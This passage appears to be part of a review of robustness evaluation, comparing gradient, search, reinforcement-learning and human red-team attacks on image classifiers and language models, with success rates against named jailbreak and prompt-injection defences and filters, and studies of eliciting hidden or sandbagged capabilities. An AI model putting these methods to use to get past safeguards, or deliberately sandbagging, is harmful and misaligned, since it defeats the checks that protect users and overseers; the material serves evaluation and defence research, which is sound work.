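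Gradient attacks can also fail because they optimise the wrong objective. One defence flagged pictures whose classification changed too much when it added noise. Standard attacks either push the classifier to abnormally high confidence or stop very close to the decision boundary, and the defence could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a picture whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. After they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the defence detected none of the altered pictures. A better gradient would not have fixed the original attack, because its objective did not include evading the detector.

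Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences. The best agent broke 21% of them. Another broke 13% of them, but 75% of a set of defences rewritten as teaching exercises. The agents used early-2025 models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

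### AutoAttack

Researchers still needed a test that did not depend on an expert's intuition, and testers of language models still lack one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. Three are white-box. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly placed squares of the picture and uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that this method could outperform white-box attacks on standard benchmarks.

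Two of the white-box attacks differ mainly in the quantity they try to increase. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a score of 10 and the wrong answer has a score of 8, which gives the right answer a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but it lowers the wrong answer's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third, so multiplying every score by the same number has no effect.

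The same fault can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marked ballots that became so confident in training that their gradients rounded to zero. A modified version of Croce and Hein's loss solved the problem.

The results for four models, in per cent of pictures still classified correctly, show how much the choice of method matters:

| Model | Gradient attack, cross-entropy | Gradient attack, Croce and Hein's loss | Third white-box attack | Square Attack | All four |
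|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training, handwritten digits | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

On the last model, a black-box attack found far more failures than one gradient attack did and far fewer than another did. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack and Square Attack would have seen that something was wrong but would still have overestimated the model's robustness by 36 points. On k-winners-take-all, the third white-box attack caused no additional errors, since the model's accuracy under that attack was 79.3%, the same as on unaltered pictures.

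Square Attack was usually weaker than the gradient attacks on colour photographs. On handwritten digits, it was the best of the four attacks on eight of nine models and tied for best on the ninth. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

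### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient attack can miss a model's failures even when the model passes all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how. An attacker can make a classifier fail by raising the score of a wrong answer or by lowering the score of the correct one, and the usual attack follows the sum of the two gradients. Suppose moving the input right lowers the correct answer's score by 3 per unit, and moving it left raises a wrong answer's score by 1 per unit. The sum points right, so the attack moves right. If the correct answer's score soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck there, even though moving far enough left would have made the wrong answer win.

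Ma and colleagues ran the five checks on four defences and found no sign of obfuscated gradients. On one defence, adversarial interpolation, PGD succeeded on 27.5% of pictures, a single-step attack on 23.1% and a black-box attack called SPSA on 24.8%. Random sampling found nothing, and an attack with no limit on how much it could change a picture always succeeded. Yet when they followed the two gradients separately before combining them, robust accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. For the other three defences it fell by 20 to 27 points.

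SPSA did not expose the problem because it estimates a gradient from the model's scores, and that gradient was the same misleading sum. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with their two-stage objective, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. Agreement between a white-box and a black-box attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness if both use the same objective.

Whether the checks detect a problem also depends on which attacks are used to run them. Croce and Hein tested what appears to be the same adversarial-interpolation model, with the same 90.25% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 66.9%, while the cross-entropy gradient attack reduced it only to 71.4%. Gomes found that an unlimited gradient attack left 4% accuracy on a model with this defence, where Ma and colleagues' attack left none. Gomes considers the checks crude because their results are mostly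 yes-or-no, while what they measure varies by degree.

AutoAttack did better. Its results were within half a percentage point of those from Ma and colleagues' own set of four attacks on all 17 models they tested. But it can also fail when a model masks its gradients. The developers of a later defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Unlimited attacks on their model also turned a blank image into something with recognisable features of the target category, which suggested that the gradients were informative. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that the model was still masking its gradients, and that a stronger adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10.

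According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests but does not protect against kinds of change the model was not trained on. Some defences that add random noise have proven guarantees, but these typically cover only very small changes, and a person could still miss larger ones.

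## Language model jailbreaks: gradient attacks, automated search and human testers compared

Gradients have been much less useful for attacking language models than for attacking image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that white-box attacks could generally break undefended image classifiers of any size completely. Automated attacks on language models typically succeed on far fewer than 100% of harmful requests, even when the model has no special defence.

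Jailbreak research also lacks a useful check. In image research, an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image is a warning sign of gradient masking. Most jailbreak attacks have no such limit to begin with, because a chatbot's user can type anything, and they still often fail. By the standards of image research, most automated jailbreak tests would count as suspect.

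### Why gradients help less with text

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in 2023, is the standard gradient attack on language models. It adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string one token at a time. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would help, but the estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes around the current token, and replacing a token is a much larger change.

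For example, let t run from 0 at the current token to 1 at a replacement, and suppose the loss along the way is 5 − 4t + 6t². The slope at the start is −4, so the gradient predicts that the swap will lower the loss from 5 to 1, but the loss rises to 7. An attacker changing a pixel could stop at t = 1/3, where the loss is lowest, but there is no token at that point. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist and then runs the model on every candidate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's original settings use 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one string of 20 tokens.

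The attack also needs a target. A classifier has one right answer, so an attacker can measure exactly how close it is to a mistake. A harmful reply can take countless forms, and the model has to write it token by token before anyone can judge it. Most gradient attacks aim instead at a fixed opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. If the phrase consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T and x is the input, the attack minimises

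L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

which takes only one pass through the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used a target of this kind because the models they studied, once they had begun a harmful reply, would continue it.

Other models often begin with the target phrase but don't go on to give a harmful answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that gave the model a better than 60% chance of opening with the target phrase. The model then finished the reply harmlessly, so the attack failed despite almost fully achieving its stated objective.

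Geisler and colleagues changed the objective and left the rest of GCG alone. Their version has the model write a few replies to the current input, and a second model scores each reply for harm. The gradient then pushes towards replies that are more harmful than average and away from the others. If R(y) is the harm score of reply y, the attack follows

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log P(y|x)]

This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defence that alters the model's activations to stop harmful output, success rose from 2% to 50%. Both attacks used the same white-box access, but an evaluator who ran only the original GCG would have reported that the defended model was nearly unbreakable.

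People can talk with a chatbot over many turns, but most automated attacks cover only one. To optimise a whole conversation, a gradient attack would have to work back through the model's own earlier replies. The model produces those replies by picking tokens, a step that has no useful derivative.

Filters cause the same problem. Many companies use one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the model's replies. The second classifier reads tokens that the model has already chosen, so gradients can't pass from the classifier's output back to the user's message, even if an evaluator has the weights of every part. Attackers on image classifiers got around such breaks with smooth approximations, but they had to design each one for the specific defence.

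### Searching for failures known to exist

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases where they knew a successful attack existed. They took passages from Wikipedia, put many short strings of tokens in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. When there were too many strings to try, they sampled a million. They kept passages that nearly always led to the same few tokens, and made the rarest token the target, with a probability of one in a million. The brute-force search had already found at least one string that produced it.

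Two white-box attacks, ARCA and GBDA, then searched the same space. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

These figures show that a white-box attack can miss most of the failures that it could have found. They do not estimate what gradient attacks can do now, because GPT-2 was already an old and small model, the target tokens were rare but not harmful, and both attacks are older than GCG. Brute force took too much computation for Carlini and colleagues to repeat the test on larger models. Schwinn and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation, in which a developer trains a model to withhold a key unless it receives one particular input. Testers would then know that a successful attack exists without finding it first.

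Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept both pictures and text. By using gradients to adjust a picture's pixels, they made every model they tried produce a chosen toxic phrase 100% of the time. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, was built on the language model Vicuna, against which the better text attack had succeeded at most 8% of the time. Pictures may put a model into internal states that no text produces, so this contrast did not prove that a successful text attack existed. The researchers conjectured that one did, and GCG's results soon supported the conjecture. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reproduces figures in which GCG succeeds on 90% of harmful requests against Vicuna and 9% against Llama 3.

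### Human testers and longer conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks. They used 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard set for jailbreak tests, and four defences applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the attacks, GCG and an older method called AutoPrompt, were white-box, and the other four were black-box.

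The human testers had much less access to the model than the two white-box attacks did. They worked through a chat window and could not see output probabilities or prefill the model's replies, though they could choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies. Up to three testers tried each behaviour in turn, each for up to 30 minutes and without seeing the others' work. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked each apparent success.

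On the three defences with open weights, the testers' success rate across behaviours was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was a closed system. Its developers had reported 0% success for every white-box and black-box attack they tried, but the human testers reached 70.4%. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly, because the set-ups differed. Still, one counterexample is enough to disprove the bounding assumption. Unless CYGNET had changed between the two tests, people using a chat window found many failures in a model that had passed white-box tests.

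The automated attacks also gave the wrong ranking of the defences. CYGNET resisted these attacks better than circuit breakers did, but the human testers succeeded more often against CYGNET than against circuit breakers.

The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from human skill. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while the automated attacks had a single turn and ran with default settings. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one turn in future work, which would help separate the effect of skill from that of extra turns. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of gradients, since the testers beat the four attacks that did not use them as well.

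### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which a third party tries to make a model act against its user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model will read.

The researchers used four kinds of attack: search, reinforcement learning, GCG, and attacks by human testers in a public competition. In the search attack, one language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, another scores the results, and the best go into the next round. The reinforcement learning attack also trains the attacking model on the scores its attempts receive. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. Its figures for search attacks on prompting defences and filters are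 for systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% or more |
| Added instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Gradient (GCG) | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
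| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
| Filters | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| Hidden checks | MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | Search, design unknown | 76% |
| Hidden checks | MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | Search, design known | 95% |

The success rate also depended on the model being defended. When the same prompting defences, filters and MELON protected GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. The researchers expect a larger budget would raise those figures.

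Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They hardly tested this advice themselves, since they ran the gradient attack GCG against only one defence, RPO, where it came within two points of reinforcement learning. They base the advice on earlier research, in which they found automated attacks slow, expensive and dependent on careful tuning.

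The other 11 defences have no gradient result to compare. For each one, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work, which is a sensible way to break a defence but not a controlled comparison of access levels. They also warn that the figures for different defences may not be comparable, because they followed each developer's test procedure.

Some of the successful attacks also had more than black-box access. The reinforcement learning attack scored its attempts partly by the probability the target model assigned to a chosen text, which is grey-box information. The attacker also read the methods section of each defence's paper. The search attack received the detector's confidence score when it targeted the filters.

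The Data Sentinel result is the most direct test of the assumption that gradient attacks show the most an attacker can achieve. This defence gives a model a secret key to repeat and treats failure to repeat it as evidence of tampering. Its developers tested it against GCG, a gradient attack, and other attacks, and reported that it detected almost all of them. A later attack using reinforcement learning got the protected model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if the defence had been absent. The gradient attack had therefore not shown the most an attacker could achieve, although the later attacker had the advantage of reading how the defence worked.

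Attacks on the defense MELON show the effect of such knowledge more cleanly. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time once the researchers gave it the paper and the implementation. Neither attack used weights or gradients, so the 19-point gain came from what amounts to outside-the-box access. An evaluator with the design documents and a chat window may do better than one with the weights but no documents.

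### People against search

The human competition drew more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, but they did not know which defence, if any, was in place. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios also used for the search attack, which succeeded on 69% of them.

That comparison is between hundreds of people and one run of one search program. Nasr and colleagues report that the program's results varied widely between runs, and they expect repeated runs to help a lot. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed on 90% of scenarios, and at least one of four on 99%. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two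 scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

Most attempts failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models, but participants still found 69 successful injections. A small team that stopped after 30 attempts could easily have found none.

The contest is good evidence that a large and varied group of human testers finds failures that a single automated run misses. It does not show whether gradients help, because the testers and the search attack both used black-box methods, without gradients.

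### Comparisons on equal terms

Nurlanov and colleagues came closer to isolating the gradient's effect. They replaced GCG's gradient-guided shortlist with random changes and gave each method about 250,000 evaluations and 20 tokens. On Llama 2 7B, random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points). Random search still needs output probabilities to measure progress, so it requires grey-box access. Moving from grey-box to white-box access added little or nothing for this task.

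Choosing better among the attempts helped far more. Because the string with the lowest loss often fails to produce a harmful reply, Nurlanov and colleagues kept a varied sample of earlier strings and checked which ones worked. Together with a stricter loss, this raised success to about 80%. GCG was not given the same improvements, so comparing 80% with 45% is not a fair test of random search against gradients. A gradient attack could also keep and check its earlier strings.

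Searching without gradients also makes it easier to attack several different models at once, because random search, unlike GCG, does not depend on how a particular model divides text into tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues developed strings against a group of open models and tested them on three other models, all now old. The strings worked on 83% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51% to Gemini Pro, compared with 54% and 13% for a transferred gradient attack. On GPT-4 Turbo the two attacks were nearly level, at 22% and 20%.

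*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compares attacks under a different common standard, a limit on how improbable their wording may be. A filter based on this limit initially stopped nearly all of GCG's strings, as well as a random-search attack called PRS. After the researchers adapted both attacks to the limit, they were the most successful of all those tested, while most others had success rates below 50% on safety-trained models. GCG uses gradients, while PRS combines random search, which does not need them, with a long template that people write for the particular model.

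### A standard black-box attack

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) presents Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), a candidate for a language-model equivalent of AutoAttack. An attacking model proposes prompts, the target replies, and a judge model scores the replies for harm. The attacking model then trains on pairs of more and less successful prompts, and the cycle repeats. IHO uses only the target's replies, so it can still run when there are filters around the target.

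The researchers allowed each attack 512 replies from the target per request. The table shows the percentage of 60 requests on which each attack succeeded. "Best other attack" means the highest score among the remaining attacks, none of which uses the target's gradients.

| Target | GCG | Best other attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 85 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 73 | 73 |
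| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0 | 32 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10 | 22 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B with continuous adversarial training | 2 | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a detector | Not applicable | 38 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and a detector | Not applicable | 13 | 35 |

On the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, GCG and IHO performed almost equally well. GCG found almost no successful attacks against defended models, and the researchers could not apply it when a detector was present. IHO had trained on the 60 requests in this comparison, but it did about as well on 40 new ones, succeeding on 72% of them against circuit breakers.

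The table compares IHO with the weak form of the gradient attack, which aims at an opening phrase. When Geisler and colleagues aimed the same attack at harmful replies, they got 50% against circuit breakers, close to IHO's 62%. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against the same defence with reinforcement learning. The methods can't be ranked from these figures because the requests, budgets and judges differed, but the results suggest that the choice of objective explains much of the gap between 0% and 62%. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same change of objective in another black-box attack, which scores the actual reply for harm and succeeds on up to 89% of requests against five open models.

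The same attack's success rate also varies widely between papers. GCG scores 53% on Llama-3-8B in this table and 9% in the one that Nurlanov and colleagues reproduce. A 20-point difference between two methods tested in separate papers is therefore very little evidence that one is better.

Automated judges add to the uncertainty. IHO trains on scores from the same judge that decides whether it has succeeded, so it may learn to raise those scores without producing real harm. One of the researchers read a sample of the replies without knowing which attack had produced them, and found that automated judging overstated success by up to 213%. At that rate, a true success rate of 20% would be reported as about 63%. After correction, IHO still did better than the two other black-box attacks in the check, which did not include GCG.

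The researchers also tried IHO on a commercial system with undisclosed defences. OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a grant for this kind of testing, so they used the reasoning model GLM-5.3-Flash instead. The automated judge scored IHO as successful on 85% of requests after training against GLM itself and on 92.5% after training against Qwen2.5-32B. The better of two rival attacks succeeded on 27.5%. GCG would have been of little use here even to an evaluator with white-box access to GLM, because the provider ran a filter between the model and the user.

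### Gradient attacks designed by AI agents

Gradient methods have improved as well. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 existing attacks and a program for scoring new ones. An agent wrote a new attack, tested it with a fixed amount of compute, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times in each run.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that reads messages and labels them safe or unsafe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing gradient attack made it give the wrong label 47.5% of the time, and the agents' best attack did so 80% of the time. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks that the agents had developed on unrelated, smaller models raised the success rate against it from 82% to 100%.

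The agents mostly combined and tuned known techniques, so the older attacks must have fallen well short of what was possible with gradients. Studies that ran those attacks with default settings, as Li and colleagues did, probably underestimated white-box testing.

Both tasks are also unusually well suited to gradient attacks. The attacker wanted an exact output, a "safe" label in one case and a single chosen word in the other, and could use gradients to optimise for it directly. Someone seeking a detailed harmful answer has no such exact target. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used reached 96% against the same defence without gradients, but on a different task, making the model take harmful actions.

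*Claudini* includes no human testers and no attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. The best gradient attack on the safeguard model failed on 8 of the 40 requests, and nobody has reported whether a human tester could succeed on those 8.

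## Capability elicitation: fine-tuning, internal edits and prompts compared

An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune the model or edit its activations, and these methods have a better record than gradient attacks on the input, at least for finding out what a model can do. The strongest experimental support for the bounding assumption comes from Che and colleagues, who tried to recover hazardous knowledge from models trained to forget it.

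### Recovering knowledge from unlearned models

Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight during training with each of the eight unlearning methods, and another team had released the remaining one. They scored every version on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

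They then tried to raise the scores with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input. Two of these, GCG and AutoPrompt, used gradients. A third searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability, and a fourth used text written by another language model. The fifth was a single handwritten prompt that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. Because GCG and AutoPrompt need the model's weights, the experiment compares changing the input with changing the model, which is not quite the same as comparing black-box with white-box access.

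The other six were "model tampering" attacks. Two added a trained perturbation, one to the vectors that represent the input tokens (the embeddings) and one to the activations in a later layer. One pruned the model, removing the least important 15% of its weights. Three fine-tuned the model, one on ordinary encyclopedia text and two on biology papers. One of the biology attacks updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

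The table gives percentage scores for the original model and, for each method, the version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness.

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
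| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning also took little compute. Most runs took between 1 and 16 training steps, while the input attack GCG needed thousands of passes through the model.

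The researchers tested whether this held for an attack they had not seen by adding a proprietary input attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the team members affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

### From a conservative estimate to a safety margin

Che and colleagues call fine-tuning a "conservative" way to estimate the success of input attacks, meaning that it errs toward overstating how vulnerable a model is to prompts. (One sentence in the paper says it overestimates robustness, which is the reverse of what the data show.) The model with Representation Rerouting scored 66% after tampering and 28% after the best input attack. If a developer offered that model only through a chat window, 66% would be a poor prediction of what users could get out of it, but a regulator might still prefer that figure to 28%.

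They make this claim only for fine-tuning. For attacks on embeddings and activations, they report that models more vulnerable to these attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks. This correlation does not establish an upper bound, because an activation attack that always recovered half of what the best prompt recovered would correlate perfectly with it and still underestimate the danger every time. The researchers also limited the size of the perturbations and applied them to one fixed opening phrase, so these attacks covered only a small part of what access to activations allows. On this evidence, an evaluator who can edit activations but not fine-tune has a useful indicator of which models are more vulnerable, but no good reason to treat the result as an upper bound.

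In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the study, Casper (2025) used the result to make an argument about safety margins. He argued that if a model has a harmful ability, fine-tuning on a few examples brings it out at least as well as any other known method, even when the ability is hidden behind an unknown trigger. Resistance to such fine-tuning could therefore be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) for a model whose weights stay private.

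A safety case concerns models that pass the test, and hardly any model in the study passed. Only TAR withstood fine-tuning, with one of nine runs raising its score by more than ten points. But TAR had also damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. Nine of the 65 models came from TAR, and the other 56 comparisons mostly show that fine-tuning elicits more capability than prompts do on models that fail both tests or fail fine-tuning alone. They are very little evidence of whether a useful model that withstood fine-tuning would also withstand prompts.

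The engineering analogy is also weaker if fine-tuning and prompting exploit different weaknesses, as they may. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five because both loads push on it in the same way. In the same experiment, the success rates of different input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, while the success rates of tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations with those of input attacks. These results are a good reason to run both kinds of attack, but they weaken the comparison between fine-tuning and a heavier load.

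The result of 64 out of 65 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because eight versions saved during one training run resemble each other closely. The study has closer to eight or nine independent cases, all built on one small model. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

Their other tests gave more mixed results. In a jailbreaking experiment with nine models, fine-tuning matched or beat the five input attacks on eight. The exception was an "uncensored" model that nobody had trained to resist jailbreaks. The tampering attacks did not generally outperform Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. For a different biology test from the UK institute, most of the tampering results added little to what ordinary WMDP-Bio scores already predicted.

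The first row of the table covers the original model, which had not undergone unlearning. The best input attack on it reached 75%, and the best tampering attack reached 71%. Fine-tuning is very good at undoing suppression, but this model had none to undo, and a better prompt elicited more. A four-point gap on one model is only a hint, but evaluators often test models that have not undergone unlearning, and those cases resemble the first row more than the other eight.

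### What human testers recovered

The five input attacks were also a weak substitute for determined human testers. Li and colleagues, whose human testers beat automated jailbreaks, ran a separate experiment on a Llama model unlearned with RMU. They removed the answer options from 43 WMDP-Bio questions, so the model had to write an answer. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes per question too short, so they could choose their questions and take as long as they liked, up to 240 hours in total.

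Their success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack and 25.6 points (11 of the 43 questions) higher than that of all six combined. About 86% of the successful attempts took more than one turn. The automated attacks included GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR. Che and colleagues also used these three among their five attacks, but adapted them to find text that would work on any question.

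Li and colleagues left out fine-tuning, so their experiment does not test whether it sets an upper bound on what human testers can achieve. It does show that the best of several automated input attacks can achieve much less than people using a chat window. On the RMU model in the table, fine-tuning or another tampering attack beat the best input attack by 23 points, and some of that gap is probably due to weak prompts.

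### Password-locked models

Nobody can be sure how much knowledge an unlearned model retains, so it is hard to say whether an attack has recovered everything. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities they could measure. They trained a model on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and on answers from a much weaker model when it did not. The trained model performs well only when given the password. An evaluator tries to restore the good performance without the password, and the score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

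For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a whole written solution contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Unlocking the ability to solve one kind of problem often unlocked others, including some locked with a different password.

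The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked model performed better than Llama 7B but below its true level, and more examples did not close the gap. If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. This usually worked, but it requires the model to produce some good attempts already. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable once models exceed the people who write the demonstrations.

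Password-locked models are a convenient substitute for models that really sandbag, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that their abilities may be easier to elicit than those of models that underperform because of acquired goals or reasoning during the test.

### When prompts are enough

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models. It also introduced a harder version, in which circuit-breaking scrambles the model's activations when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompts and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions in that study, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended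 fine-tuning as the standard method.

Later results on the same kind of model are less favourable to fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of fine-tuning and two prompting methods, a prefill and a prompt with five worked examples. Four larger models sandbagged because their instructions gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. The rest were locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows accuracy in per cent, which for the four larger models was measured on general-knowledge questions. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs.

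| Model | Prefill | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning, LoRA | Fine-tuning, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, instructed to sandbag | 31 | 16 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B, instructed to sandbag | 68 | 73 | 57 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructed to sandbag | 42 | 51 | 60 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructed to sandbag | 28 | 20 | 74 | Not reported |
| Mistral base, password-locked | 57 | 58 | 39 | 28 |
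| Mistral instruct, password-locked | 50 | 51 | 21 | 18 |
| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 61 | 27 | 55 | 58 |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 25 | 28 | 34 | 29 |

The better prompt beat the better form of fine-tuning on four of the eight models and did worse on the other four. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have missed most of Llama-3.3-70B's ability. Fine-tuning alone would have given the password-locked instruct model a score below chance, although the model scored 51% with five examples in an ordinary prompt.

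The averages somewhat understate what fine-tuning can achieve. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance would fine-tune it several times and keep the best result, and on some models the runs varied widely. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B had a mean of 64% and a spread of 19 points, so a good run may well have beaten the prompt's 73%. On the password-locked instruct model, the 30-point gap is too large to attribute confidently to variation between runs.

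Fine-tuning probably did badly there because the researchers used only a few demonstrations, on a multiple-choice task for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. How well prompts work also depends on how the developers trained the password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues put a correctly answered example into their multiple-choice training prompts, so their model learned to answer badly even after seeing a correct answer. Le and colleagues cite work that found earlier password locks only weakly resistant to prompting. When an ability comes back after five examples in a prompt, this may therefore be due more to a weak lock than to the strength of prompting.

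Combining internal edits with prompting sometimes helped. Niyigaba and colleagues compared how a model's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) worked together when the model answered honestly and when it sandbagged. Switching off the heads whose connections had weakened most, and adding five examples to the prompt, raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 20% to 47%, still far below the 74% from fine-tuning.

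### Why steering failed, and a version that worked

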